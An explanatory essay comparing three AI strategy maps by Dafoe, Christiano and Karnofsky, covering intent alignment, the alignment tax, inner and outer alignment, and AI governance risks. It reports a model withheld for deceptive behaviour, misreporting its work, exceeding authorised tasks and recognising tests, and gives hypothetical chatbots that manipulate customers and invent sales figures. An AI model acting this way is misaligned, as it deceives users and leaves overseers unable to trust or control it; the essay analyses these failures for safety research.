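# Maps of what it takes for AI to go well, with technical alignment as one branch

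## What the three maps are and where they came from

Several researchers have written strategy maps, documents that divide the work of making advanced AI go well into branches. One branch is technical alignment, the engineering problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Three such maps are Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda; Paul Christiano's "AI alignment landscape" (2019), a diagram with a short post; and the essays on "the most important century" that Holden Karnofsky began publishing in 2021.

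People choosing a career or a grant use these maps to see what has to be done for advanced AI to turn out well, and how much of that is technical alignment. An aligned AI can still lead to a bad outcome. For example, a system that faithfully carries out a dictator's wishes is a technical success, but it leaves the people who live under the dictator worse off. Christiano's tree therefore splits "making AI go well" into alignment, competence and coping with AI's impacts. Dafoe sets the governance of AI beside the technical work of making it safe. Karnofsky adds a set of issues other than misalignment, and what he calls the deployment problem, which is what a careful developer should do when others are less careful.

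### Alignment, governance and transformative AI

Alignment has several meanings in this literature, and Christiano uses a narrow one. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he called it intent alignment, meaning that an AI system "is trying to do what you want it to do". His usual example of failure is a system that wants the long-run future to contain a lot of paperclips, while humanity wants human flourishing.

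Suppose two neighbours take turns looking after a flat while its owner travels. The first wants to help but knows nothing about plants, and waters the cactus every day until it rots. The second keeps every plant healthy so that the owner will trust him with the key again, which he plans to use for his own ends. The first neighbour is aligned in Christiano's sense, and the second is not. The first lacks competence, which is how well someone does what they are trying to do, including how well they understand the world and the person they are helping. A note about cacti would fix the first neighbour's mistake but would not change the second's motives, and his healthy plants give the owner no reason to worry.

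The example's weak point is that it relies on human motives. Christiano has called his own definition extremely imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a trained system, and he thinks "what you want" is even harder to define. Dafoe also uses "aligned" more broadly, warning of systems "not fully aligned with human values". An assistant could do its honest best for one employer and still fall well short of full alignment with human values.

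Governance is the part of the work that concerns institutions. Dafoe (2019), in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, used the word in two senses. Descriptively, it means the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. Normatively, it means a good set of such processes, usually ones that are effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. His 2018 agenda distinguished AI safety, which covers the technical questions of how people build AI, from AI governance, which covers the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it. For example, a test that shows whether a model deceives its users belongs to safety, while a law requiring companies to run that test before release belongs to governance. Safety in this sense is broader than intent alignment, because a well-meaning system that rots the cactus is also a safety failure.

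Transformative AI is the term whose meaning varies most between authors. Dafoe means advanced AI that could bring radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. In 2016, Karnofsky had defined it more narrowly, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Dafoe quoted that definition and explained why he chose an intermediate one. He argued that a wider term lets researchers join the general conversation about AI's effects, most of which is not about changes on that scale. It also keeps them alert to small beginnings, since the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. He acknowledged that a wider term may draw attention away from the largest impacts. A system that upset the nuclear balance but left the economy much as it was could be transformative by Dafoe's definition,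 but probably not by Karnofsky's.

### The authors and their readers

Dafoe came to AI from the study of war and peace. In 2017 he was an assistant professor of political science at Yale and a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. That year he called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy" in a talk in Boston at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find where money and effort do the most good. The first draft of his agenda is dated July 2017.

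The field hardly existed. In an interview published the following May, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe compared it to technical AI safety two years earlier. He also passed on a story about a doctoral student and their supervisor who ran into each other at a conference in Puerto Rico, neither having realised that the other cared about safety. By the time of the interview, he was directing the Centre for the Governance of AI at the Oxford institute, with almost a dozen people working on the problem, and was working on what he called a "research landscape document".

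Version 1.0, released on 27 August 2018, sorts its questions into the technical landscape, AI politics and "AI ideal governance". In the interview, and in an earlier Stanford talk preserved as CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe had called the third group "AI governance", which was also the name for the problem as a whole. Renaming the group left "AI governance" free to name the field, which is how later writers mostly use it.

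Dafoe addressed the preface to scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes, "such as many in the Effective Altruism community". He also wanted to reach social scientists, and Oxford Talks' *AI Governance* (2018) lists him presenting the agenda to the university's international relations colloquium that October. He later moved to the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, where by 2025 he directed work on frontier safety and governance.

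Christiano has a doctorate in statistical learning theory from Berkeley and led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He drew his map while he was there. He presented the tree at EA Global in 2019 and posted the slide, with a few lines of text, to the Alignment Forum, a website for technical researchers. He wanted to show how intent alignment fits into the larger job and how his own projects fit into intent alignment, and he added that he often wished people were clearer about some of these distinctions.

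He has since founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board. A day after joining, he wrote that he did not think the AI industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*).

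Karnofsky, who is neither an engineer nor an academic, co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence behind them, and then Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that takes larger risks. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he explained that Open Philanthropy was making very large decisions about money and talent based on a hypothesis spread across conversations, whiteboard sessions and Google Docs, where sceptics couldn't examine it. His colleagues wrote technical reports to expose the reasoning, but the reports were dense, and nobody had put the pieces together for an interested layperson, so he did. The roadmap, Karnofsky's *"Most important century" series* (2021), is dated 30 June 2021, and Karnofsky's *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021) followed on 14 September.

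Karnofsky joined Anthropic, an AI company, in 2025. He still worked there in 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* His wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded the company and is its president, and he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he is "not exactly a neutral party" about it. He had already thanked her as an early reader in the acknowledgements of the 2021 series, four years before he took the job. These ties deserve some weight in reading his views on what a leading AI developer ought to do.

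The three maps are also less independent than their different origins suggest. Dafoe thanks Karnofsky among those who most helped the agenda, and Dafoe's *GovAI Annual Report 2018* lists Open Philanthropy among his centre's funders. Karnofsky says in *The "most important century" blog post series*, on his blog Cold Takes, that he has few or no claims to originality and that a huge amount of his thinking comes from Christiano, Carl Shulman and Dario Amodei. So if all three maps put something beside alignment, that is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. It shows that a fairly small community, which took extreme risks from AI seriously early on, did not think alignment was the whole job.

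### An essay, a list and a tree

The three maps also take different forms. A map's form affects whether a reader can infer that its parts are meant to cover everything, that they don't overlap, or that their order reflects importance.

In his essays, Karnofsky commits himself to a connected argument that the long-run future could be radically unfamiliar, that AI could bring it on quickly and probably within this century, and that people are not ready. If the forecast about AI is badly wrong, the case for this century in particular fails. He makes no such commitment about the problems he names along the way, so he can leave one out or name two that overlap without contradicting himself.

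The title ranks centuries rather than tasks. He was cautious about recommending tasks at first. In Cold Takes he offered a "Call to Vigilance" instead of a call to action, because he thought many of the things people could do might make matters better or worse and it was hard to say which. By July 2025 he was more definite. In the interview with Wiblin he listed 39 projects he would like to see happen, and said the field now had plenty of work with clear goals.

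Dafoe's agenda is a list of research questions, which commits him to very little, and he is open about this. He says in the preface that it tries to be comprehensive in posing questions that could be pivotal, but a few paragraphs later that it is not "close to comprehensive". He describes his three clusters as areas where conversation is likely to be denser, and expects most work in one to engage with the others. He deliberately avoids giving strong advice about priorities. Instead, he says researchers should weigh how important, tractable and neglected a question is, then specialise according to their own advantages and interests. He had already told Wiblin and Harris that nobody knew the core problems well enough to justify searching for the single best one.

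The agenda still does some ranking. Dafoe introduces the questions about international security with the words "Potentially most importantly". The whole agenda also leans towards extreme risks, partly because its intended readers care about them and partly because he thinks markets are less likely to deal with them. He adds that extreme risks are not necessarily the most important ones, so the absence of a moderate harm from the agenda doesn't show that he thinks it matters less. A drawback of such a loose list is that almost nothing could show it to be wrong, because anyone who finds a missing question can add it.

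Of the three maps, Christiano's tree implies the most. A tree splits a goal into parts, then splits the parts again. Read strictly, this means that success on every branch would achieve the goal, and that each piece of work belongs in only one place. A critic can test these implications by looking for a danger that would remain after every branch had succeeded, or for a problem that sits on two branches and cannot be solved on either one alone. It is less clear that Christiano meant his tree to be read this strictly. He does not say in his short post that the boxes are exhaustive, and a slide for a talk has to leave things out.

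The tree does not rank its branches either. The boxes Christiano highlighted on the slide mark where he spends most of his time. In 2018 he had defended his narrow definition of alignment partly by arguing that the problems it leaves out are much less urgent. The researcher Wei Dai objected that some of those problems, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting them from manipulation by AI systems, looked crucial and urgent to him. Christiano took the remark back, writing that it is bad to use a definition to set research priorities by implication, and that it was not obvious to him that alignment should come ahead of the problems he had left out.

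## Christiano's tree: intent alignment, competence and coping with impacts

Of the three branches at the top of Christiano's tree, only the alignment branch divides again and again until it reaches particular research methods. In outline, the tree looks like this:

```
Make AI go well
|-- Make AI competent
|-- Make AI aligned *
|   |-- Pay the alignment tax
|   `-- Reduce the alignment tax *
|       |-- Advance alignable algorithms
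|       `-- Make existing algorithms alignable *
|           |-- Planning
|           |-- Deduction
|           `-- Learning *
|               |-- Inner alignment
|               `-- Outer alignment *
|                   |-- Learn from a teacher
|                   `-- Go beyond the teacher *
|                       |-- Extrapolate from the teacher
|                       |-- Infer robust preferences
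|                       `-- Build a better teacher *
|                           (amplification *, debate)
`-- Cope with the impacts of AI
```

The asterisks mark the boxes Christiano highlighted as his main work. They lead through learning to amplification, a method for training AI systems on questions that no single person can answer.

Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* doesn't explain its boxes, so most of what we know about their meaning comes from his other writing and from early readers such as Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research. In *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* (Shah, 2019), he noted that the alignment tax, or what people give up by insisting on an aligned system, applies to only one of the three branches. He also noted that policy work appears in two places and that the upper levels depend very little on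 what kind of AI people end up building.

### Trying and succeeding

The wording of the definition of intent alignment comes from *Clarifying “AI alignment”* (Christiano, 2018), which describes an AI system, A, as aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do."

Christiano lists several ways an aligned system can still fail. It may misread an instruction, miss a side effect because it knows too little about the world, or not realise that a side effect is bad because it knows too little about the person it is trying to help.

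In Christiano's example of a misunderstanding, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned, because A bought the apples in an attempt to do what H wants. He reads "what H wants" de dicto, as a description that A is acting on. On a de re reading, the phrase would refer to the thing H actually wants, oranges, and A would not be aligned. Christiano thought the de re reading was defensible but avoided it, partly because it would bring many extra problems into alignment, and he expected those to need quite different techniques.

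An aligned system also has to decide when to ask H. Christiano says it should weigh how important the decision is to H, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. But it can get this wrong, for example by not understanding when it is fine to interrupt. So a system that buys apples for a year without asking could still be aligned, if it honestly believed that H would rather not hear from it.

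That result is uncomfortable, and a critic questioned it in the discussion under the post. The critic's example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people value from what they do. If the system starts with bad assumptions about human behaviour, it may infer something that nobody values and then pursue it very capably. The critic asked when being wrong about what the user wants becomes pursuing something unrelated, and Christiano's definition doesn't give a threshold.

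The opposite case is a system that understands people very well but doesn't care about them. Suppose an insurer's sales chatbot can tell when a customer is lonely and uses this to sell him a policy he doesn't need. The chatbot isn't aligned with the customer, but it may be perfectly aligned with the insurer, because the definition always refers to a particular operator. If the chatbot then notices that the insurer only checks the number of reported sales, it might start inventing some. In that case it understands both the customer and the insurer but is aligned with neither, and teaching it more about people would only make it better at fooling them.

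High stakes don't change the classification. A hospital's AI system that sets chemotherapy doses might be trying to do what the doctors want, but confuse two units of measurement and kill a patient. By Christiano's definition the system is aligned, and the death results from a failure of competence. Many people would find it odd to call such a system aligned, but in this sense the word doesn't imply that a system is safe.

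Motives are still worth treating separately, because after the death an aligned system would help the hospital find the error, while a misaligned one might hide it. Shah makes a related argument about prevention. He thinks that systems with the right motivation will "hopefully" check with people before taking unusual, irreversible actions, so the reliability of their other abilities matters less. However, a system can only check if it recognises that an action is unusual, and the hospital system treated the dose as ordinary. Shah's argument is therefore stronger for large, obvious decisions than for routine ones whose errors go unnoticed.

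One mistake on Christiano's list is harder to contain. He says that an aligned system might build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. This would be a failure of competence in the older system and of alignment in the newer one, and people would then have to deal with a system that doesn't share the older one's good intentions.

A system's motives are also hard to determine. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to infer them from the training objective. He points out that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that a person's incentive is to have as many descendants as possible. A developer can therefore know exactly what it rewarded in training without knowing what the system is trying to do.

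### The alignment tax

The alignment branch first splits into paying the alignment tax and reducing it. The tax is what a developer loses by insisting that its system be aligned. The aligned version may perform worse, come out later or cost more to make than the version it would have built otherwise.

An imaginary developer has a model that will earn money for 20 months before a newer one replaces it. Without any alignment work, customers will pay $10 million a month for it. Alignment work makes the model slightly less useful, so customers will pay $9.5 million a month instead. The work also delays the release by two months and costs $9 million in staff, computing and human feedback. Either version costs $150 million to build and run.

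| | Without alignment work | With alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| Months on sale | 20 | 18 |
| Income per month | $10 million | $9.5 million |
| Total income | $200 million | $171 million |
| Ordinary costs | $150 million | $150 million |
| Cost of the alignment work | $0 | $9 million |
| Profit | $50 million | $12 million |

The tax is $38 million, made up of $10 million from lower performance, $19 million from the delay, and $9 million from the work itself. That is 19% of the developer's potential income but 76% of its potential profit. A cost that sounds modest when described as a small loss of performance can therefore take most of a company's potential profit.

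The tax would be zero if the aligned version worked just as well, came out on the same day and cost nothing extra. The developer would then have no commercial reason to release the unaligned version. LessWrong's entry *Alignment tax* describes the other extreme, where aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so people must use an unaligned system or go without. The imaginary developer would abandon the aligned version long before that. If the delay were four months instead of two, the aligned version would lose $7 million, even though it would still be worth 95% as much to customers each month.

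According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax*, people can respond to the tax by persuading individual developers to pay it or by helping groups coordinate so that they can all pay it. The table optimistically assumes that customers wait for the aligned version. A rival that skips the alignment work could sign them up during the two-month delay and keep them. If all developers agreed to wait, none would lose customers this way.

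Governments can also change developers' incentives. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* describes regulation as a tax on unaligned approaches, and compares it to the rules that made companies bear the cost of pollution and unsafe products. If a regulator fined the imaginary developer $40 million for releasing the unaligned version, the profit from that version would fall to $10 million, and the aligned version would become the better choice. The fine would not change the cost of alignment, so on the tree it counts as getting developers to pay the alignment tax. A technique that cut the delay from two months to one would instead reduce the alignment tax, from $38 million to $28.5 million.

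The table also leaves out effects on anyone but the developer. If the unaligned version would do $1 billion of damage to other people, then $38 million is well worth spending to avoid it, but the developer's accounts wouldn't show this. This is one reason paying the tax is partly a job for policy.

Shah noticed that Christiano doesn't attach a tax to competence. He broadly agreed, because he sees motivation as the main technical problem whose solution specifically improves long-term safety. A commercial explanation also fits, since customers pay for competent systems and developers therefore don't need to be persuaded to do most of the work on competence.

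However, some competence costs more than customers will pay. The hospital might be happy with a system that its developer tested for a month, even if only a year of testing would have exposed the confusion over units. Like the alignment work in the table, the extra 11 months of testing add to the cost of a safe system, and a careless rival could skip them. Christiano is right that the market rewards competence in general, but it's less clear that it rewards enough reliability in rare, dangerous cases.

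### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it said that it wouldn't, because the model had failed to meet its safety and alignment standards. Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

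The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had got better on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. The improvement and the failures may have been connected, since a model that never gives up may also be more willing to push past a limit. The reports don't establish this, but Jain told the press that "there's a trade-off" for anything to do with safety and alignment.

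The clearest part of the tax was the delay, which lasted 17 to 47 days. OpenAI had planned to release the original model sometime in October, but released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November instead. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI kept the underlying model to train it further. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, launched a new model the day OpenAI cancelled its own.

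We can't tell how much of that delay was due to alignment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems for a time, and that it presented GPT-6.2 Astra as better and more efficient at professional work. Some of the delay would have gone into those improvements. OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons to hold the model back, since businesses don't want software that misreports its own work. It also faced a lawsuit in which Florida's attorney general sought to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks.

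The case shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay of several weeks after a bad alignment test, even with a rival close behind. It is much weaker evidence about whether the same company would accept a year's delay.

It's also unclear how much the delay improved alignment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra, the version before the cancelled one, on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Jain had faulted the cancelled model partly for how it told users about its work, so the released model was still weak in that area. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores may therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground.

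OpenAI's tests don't fit Christiano's distinction neatly either, because they measure behaviour and his definition is about motives. A model that exceeds its authority may have misunderstood the limits, which would be a failure of competence, or it may have understood and ignored them. An inaccurate report looks more like deception, but a model could also lose track of what it did. OpenAI had good reason to withhold the model whatever the cause. The distinction matters more for fixing the problem, since clearer instructions might help a confused model but would do little for one that ignores them.

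The tree also has no obvious place for another of OpenAI's precautions, which was to resume training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. This limits the damage a model can do, whatever its motives. In his 2018 post, Christiano explicitly excluded such measures from alignment, giving the example of putting an AI in a really secure box, because alignment means avoiding the bad motives in the first place. Containment might belong under coping with impacts, if that branch covers the impacts of misaligned systems, but Christiano doesn't say in his short post whether it does.

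Decisions not to release a model are also hard to place in the tree. Shah noted that policy work appears in two parts of it, as help with paying technical taxes and as help with handling AI's impacts, and that better coordination often helps with both. His example was GPT-2, a language model whose publication caused concern in 2019. He wrote that this concern allowed researchers to develop ways to detect machine-written text, which he put under paying the tax, and to coordinate on when not to release models, which he put under handling impacts.

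Each of his examples could also fit in the other box. A tool that detects machine-written text helps people live with a model that already exists, which sounds like handling its impacts. Holding back a model until it behaves better, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, is a way of paying the alignment tax. The two boxes are still useful because they describe different purposes. But work on release policy doesn't fit in one place on the tree, and the tree gives the people who do it little help in deciding which purpose to put first.

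### From algorithms to teachers

Christiano's tree includes two ways to reduce the alignment tax. Researchers can improve algorithms that are already easy to align until they compete with the best ones, or find ways to align the algorithms that already perform best. Suppose one medical program follows rules that a doctor can read, while another uses a neural network, which learns from examples and whose reasoning is much harder to follow. If the neural network is better at diagnosis, researchers could try to improve the readable program or make the network trustworthy.

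The kind of AI starts to matter one level further down, where Christiano distinguishes planning, deduction and learning. A planning algorithm goes wrong when it judges plans by a standard that people don't share. For example, a route planner that considers only travel time may send lorries past a primary school. The danger of deduction is less obvious, because valid reasoning from true premises gives true conclusions. But people choose the premises and the rules, and if they choose badly, a powerful system could act on the resulting conclusions. Learning goes wrong in the same way when engineers reward the wrong thing.

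Christiano mostly worked on learning, but Shah observed that nothing above this level of the tree depends much on that choice. The upper part can therefore still apply if the technology changes, which is useful for a map that people may consult for years. Shah wasn't sure this would hold for every change. He thought the division might fit powerful deductive algorithms less well, depending on how they became powerful, and he wanted more concrete descriptions of advanced systems and their risks. The generality is also a drawback, because someone who reads only the top levels learns which jobs need doing but not how an AI system would go wrong.

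For learning systems, Christiano splits alignment into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means choosing an objective such that a system pursuing it does what people want. Inner alignment means making sure the trained system pursues that objective, including in new situations.

Suppose engineers train a program to find its way out of mazes, and every practice maze happens to have a red arrow at the exit. The engineers reward the program for getting out, which is what they want, so the outer objective is fine. But the program may have learned to go to red arrows instead. The practice mazes can't reveal this, because both aims lead to the same place. If it has, then in a maze with the arrow in a dead end, it will go to the dead end. This is a failure of inner alignment in Christiano's sense, and the program's skill at navigation only gets it to the wrong place faster.

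Researchers have several possible tools for inner alignment. In adversarial training, they search for situations in which the system behaves badly and train it on those. With transparency tools, they look inside the system to see what it has learned. With verification, they try to prove that it will stay within certain limits. Engineers also use these tools to make systems reliable in general, but Shah explained that they appear under alignment because people may need them to make sure a system's good motives hold up in new situations. He thinks this matters more than making its abilities hold up. In the maze example, this priority would mean checking first that the program is trying to get out, and only then that it can.

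Outer alignment divides again, according to whether a teacher understands the task. If one does, the system can copy the teacher, learn from the teacher's feedback, or work out what the teacher values and pursue that. These methods suit jobs that people already do well, such as answering a customer's letter. Christiano treated this case as the easier one.

Training a system to do better than any teacher could is harder. One approach is to rely on the system to extrapolate sensibly from what it learned, but learning systems have often done badly in situations unlike their training. Another is to work out what people really value, as opposed to what they say or do, and train the system on that. This requires knowing which human choices are mistakes. If a man says he wants to be healthy but smokes every day, he may value smoking, or he may value health and keep slipping. More observations of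 him smoking won't settle which is true unless researchers already assume something about how people make mistakes.

Christiano's preferred approach was to build a better teacher. In amplification, a person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone, breaks it into smaller ones, and passes these to AI assistants. For example, an engineer deciding whether a city should replace a bridge might ask one assistant about corrosion, another about traffic and a third about costs, and then combine their answers. Researchers train a new AI system to give the answer the whole group would have given. The engineer then uses copies of the new system as assistants on harder questions, and the process repeats.

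If this works, the teacher improves along with the student, so the student never has to learn from someone who doesn't understand the task. The approach depends on whether people can break hard questions into easier ones without losing something important. A city could get good answers about corrosion, traffic and costs and still make a bad decision because nobody thought to ask about flooding. The approach also depends on the system staying aligned at every repetition, since each version helps to teach the next.

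The neighbouring method, debate, has AI systems argue against each other while a person judges. It requires judging to be easier than debating, and lying to be harder than exposing a lie. Under those conditions, a person can supervise arguments they could never have come up with themselves.

### The branch with almost nothing on it

The alignment branch goes down to training methods such as amplification and debate, but the branch for coping with the impacts of AI is little more than a label, with no methods listed under it.

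Shah attributed one of the gaps, the missing tax, to a lack of space. He expected that coping with impacts would also need extra work, though perhaps not technical work. This seems a fair reading of the whole branch. Christiano made the slide to explain where his own research fits, so it shows that area in the most detail, and what it leaves out shouldn't be taken as something he considers unnecessary.

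In Filan's 2021 interview for AXRP, Christiano also named two kinds of danger, apart from misalignment, that could go on the branch. One comes from the speed of change. He expects AI to compress decades of change into a few years or months, so a future war might arrive very soon in calendar time. People living through it would see it as caused by AI. He compares this to calling nuclear war a risk of the industrial revolution, which he thinks is reasonable. But much of the work of avoiding such a war would fall to a later civilisation largely run by AI systems. If those systems were looking out for human interests, they would have a lot of time, by their own standards, to think about the problem.

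The other kind of danger arises early, before AI systems are competent enough to help much, so people have to do a lot of the work themselves. The danger of this kind that scared Christiano most concerns how humanity decides what it wants. AI will change how people talk to each other and think about living together, and machines may end up doing most of the thinking. People could slowly come to want something they would once have rejected. They would then be happy with the result, and no outsider would tell them to try again. He said this resembles alignment, because people don't get many attempts at it.

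So the bare branch doesn't mean that Christiano thought its problems were small. Technical researchers also have a reason to leave it to others. Courts, governments and competition authorities already deal with conflicts between people and companies and could adapt to many of the conflicts that AI creates, while no comparable institution was checking the motives of trained systems. That argument is weaker for the danger that scared Christiano most, because courts and governments don't usually protect a society from gradual changes in its views.

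The lack of detail still affects people who use the tree. A student who wants to work on alignment can follow it down to a research method and start reading, but one who worries about a government using aligned AI to stay in power forever finds only the words "cope with the impacts of AI", with no hint about where to begin or which problems are urgent. If funders and students choose the areas that the tree covers in detail, this branch may stay undeveloped regardless of its importance.

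The vague label also makes the tree harder to criticise. If a critic names any danger beyond alignment and competence, such as unemployment, war or dictatorship, a defender can reply that it belongs under coping with impacts. That reply protects the tree's claim to cover everything, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do about the danger. Dafoe's agenda, published a year earlier, already contained much of the missing detail. Many of its questions would fit on this branch, and others would fit under paying the alignment tax.

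## Dafoe's agenda: AI governance beside technical safety

Dafoe started from the people around an AI system, a year before Christiano drew his tree around the system and its motives. He described the AI governance problem as devising "global norms, policies, and institutions" to ensure, as far as possible, that people develop and use advanced AI beneficially. He placed this problem beside AI safety, which deals with the technical side of building AI.

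He also described the aim of governance in more practical terms, as raising the odds that the people who build and use advanced AI have the goals, incentives, worldview, time, training, resources, support and organisational home they need to do so for humanity's benefit. Time matters, for example, when an engineer at an AI company knows which test would expose a dangerous flaw, but the test takes three weeks and her manager has promised a release on Friday. Her company or a law could fix this by letting her finish the test, with no scientific discovery needed.

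To show why the work was urgent, Dafoe asked readers to imagine that in a year a leading laboratory sees a breakthrough coming. It concludes that a big push would give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, in areas such as hacking, persuasion and AI research. It doesn't know which ability will come first, how to make the system safe, or how hard that will be. Dafoe wanted researchers to have advice ready for the laboratory, for governments and for the public. Karnofsky later called the laboratory's side of this question the deployment problem.

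### Building a city

Dafoe divides the field into three clusters and compares them to parts of building a new city. The technical landscape is like the price and strength of steel, which builders need to know. AI politics is like the conflict among developers, residents and businesses, who want different things and can hurt each other in pursuing them. Ideal governance is like working out which infrastructure, laws and norms would make the best city, and proposing a plan that these groups could agree on.

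In the technical landscape cluster, Dafoe first asks whether progress could be rapid and broad, with many powerful abilities arriving almost at once. He puts this question first because, if so, much of the other work in the cluster would be unproductive. For example, there would be little point in studying whether automated hacking will arrive before automated science if both arrive in the same month.

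One way this could happen is through inputs that are useless without each other. Dafoe illustrates it with a function in which progress equals the level of the scarcest input:

f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z)

Suppose AI progress requires algorithms, data and computing power. If algorithms are at 0 and the other two are at 1, progress is 0, and a single advance in algorithms raises it to 1. Dafoe calls this an unjammed bottleneck. If algorithms and data are both at 0 and computing power is at 1, the computing power is an overhang, a reserve that has no effect until the other inputs catch up. A government that tracked only what AI systems could do would see no progress and then a great deal, which is a good reason to measure the inputs too, as Dafoe proposes.

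He also asks how new abilities would change the balance between attack and defence. If defending a power grid against AI hackers takes fewer resources than attacking it, several rival powers can coexist fairly safely. If attacking takes fewer, each has more reason to fear the others and act first.

In Dafoe's agenda, AI politics covers domestic affairs, the world economy and international security. In the past, a dictator who wanted to crush a protest needed soldiers who were willing to do it, and Dafoe asks what happens if autonomous weapons remove that check. He asks whether countries will pour money into national AI champions, and how that would fit with free trade. On security, he asks when a state would take control of AI research, and how much the size of the leader's advantage matters in a race.

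Dafoe also conjectures that states are more likely to cooperate over AI when they share a strong interest in a deal, trust each other, agree on what compliance means, can check it easily, would lose little if the other side cheated, and would gain little by cheating themselves. He thought AI compared badly with other domains on the last four, but could do better on shared interest if states came to see unrestricted racing as a threat to everyone's existence. He was also fairly hopeful about trust, because China and the West got on better than the parties to most arms races. But he wrote this in the year the United States began a trade war with China, which he mentions, so the hope about trust was already fragile.

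If states did agree, they could set up bodies of very different strengths. The weakest that Dafoe describes would only write safety standards. A stronger one would check compliance and authorise states to punish breaches, as the World Trade Organization does. A third could enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would have a monopoly on the dangerous technology, outside the control of the great powers. Dafoe called the weakest feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. He was more guarded about the others, and asked whether great powers would ever give up enough power to a global body.

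In the ideal governance cluster, Dafoe asks what governance systems people would build if they could cooperate well enough. He asks which values different cultures and governments share, and which voting rules and constitutional limits would stop a powerful institution from sliding into tyranny. He sees security and autonomy as two crucial principles at present, and thinks they conflict. Preventing anyone from building a catastrophic system may require extensive surveillance of AI projects and the power to shut them down, but whoever holds that power could abuse it. He therefore looks for the arrangement that infringes least on people's freedom and still works.

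Plans of this kind can be useful long before anyone can carry them out in full. Dafoe's 2019 slides give the example of the windfall clause, a company's promise to share its profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year, with all of humanity. He expected that adopting it would cost a company almost nothing. If a company has a 1 in 200 chance of one day making $1.2 trillion in a single year, it would owe $200 billion in that case, so the clause's expected cost is $1 billion, and the board would discount even that because it is so far off. Once the company is making $900 billion a year, the same promise looks very expensive, which is why Dafoe wants to settle such principles while the stakes are low. However, a promise made when a company is small may be hard to enforce once it is very rich.

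Dafoe calls ideal governance the least developed cluster, both in his document and among people who work on AI governance. The length of a section isn't a reliable measure of its importance, though, because he warns in the preface that he covers topics beyond his expertise, some in less detail than they deserve. He calls the document "an introduction, not the introduction" and invites specialists to fill the gaps.

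In the preface, Dafoe also declines to name a single priority, but he says which questions matter less in which futures. Domestic politics generally matters less if general AI arrives within ten years of 2018, when he was writing. The world economy matters most while AI has no strategic military use, because he expects security concerns to dominate after that.

### Four catastrophes

The preface also narrows the agenda's focus to extreme risks. Dafoe justifies this partly by the interests of his readers and the failures of markets. He also argues that risks are often more urgent to anticipate than opportunities, and that preventing a loss does a lot for people's welfare because many people mind losses more than they enjoy gains. He says he doesn't necessarily think the extreme dangers are probable. He names four sources of catastrophe, only one of which is a failure of alignment.

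One of the risks Dafoe describes is robust totalitarianism, which could arise even if AI systems do what they are told. Sensors, lie detection and people's digital traces could help a government find its opponents before they organise. Manipulation tools could win over some of the remaining opponents, and autonomous weapons could suppress the rest. Each of these takes away something that has brought dictators down in the past, such as a secret opposition or an army that changes sides.

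Great-power war could come about in several ways. AI might help one country find the submarines its rival would use to retaliate against a nuclear attack, and the rival might then strike first, before it loses them. A war could also start without anyone choosing it, if a crisis escalates faster than people can manage. Elsewhere in the agenda, Dafoe describes a smaller event of this kind, the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading produced 20,000 erroneous trades and the US financial market suddenly lost a trillion dollars in value. Automatic safeguards ended the crash before any person could step in, but two armies in a crisis have no shared safeguard like that.

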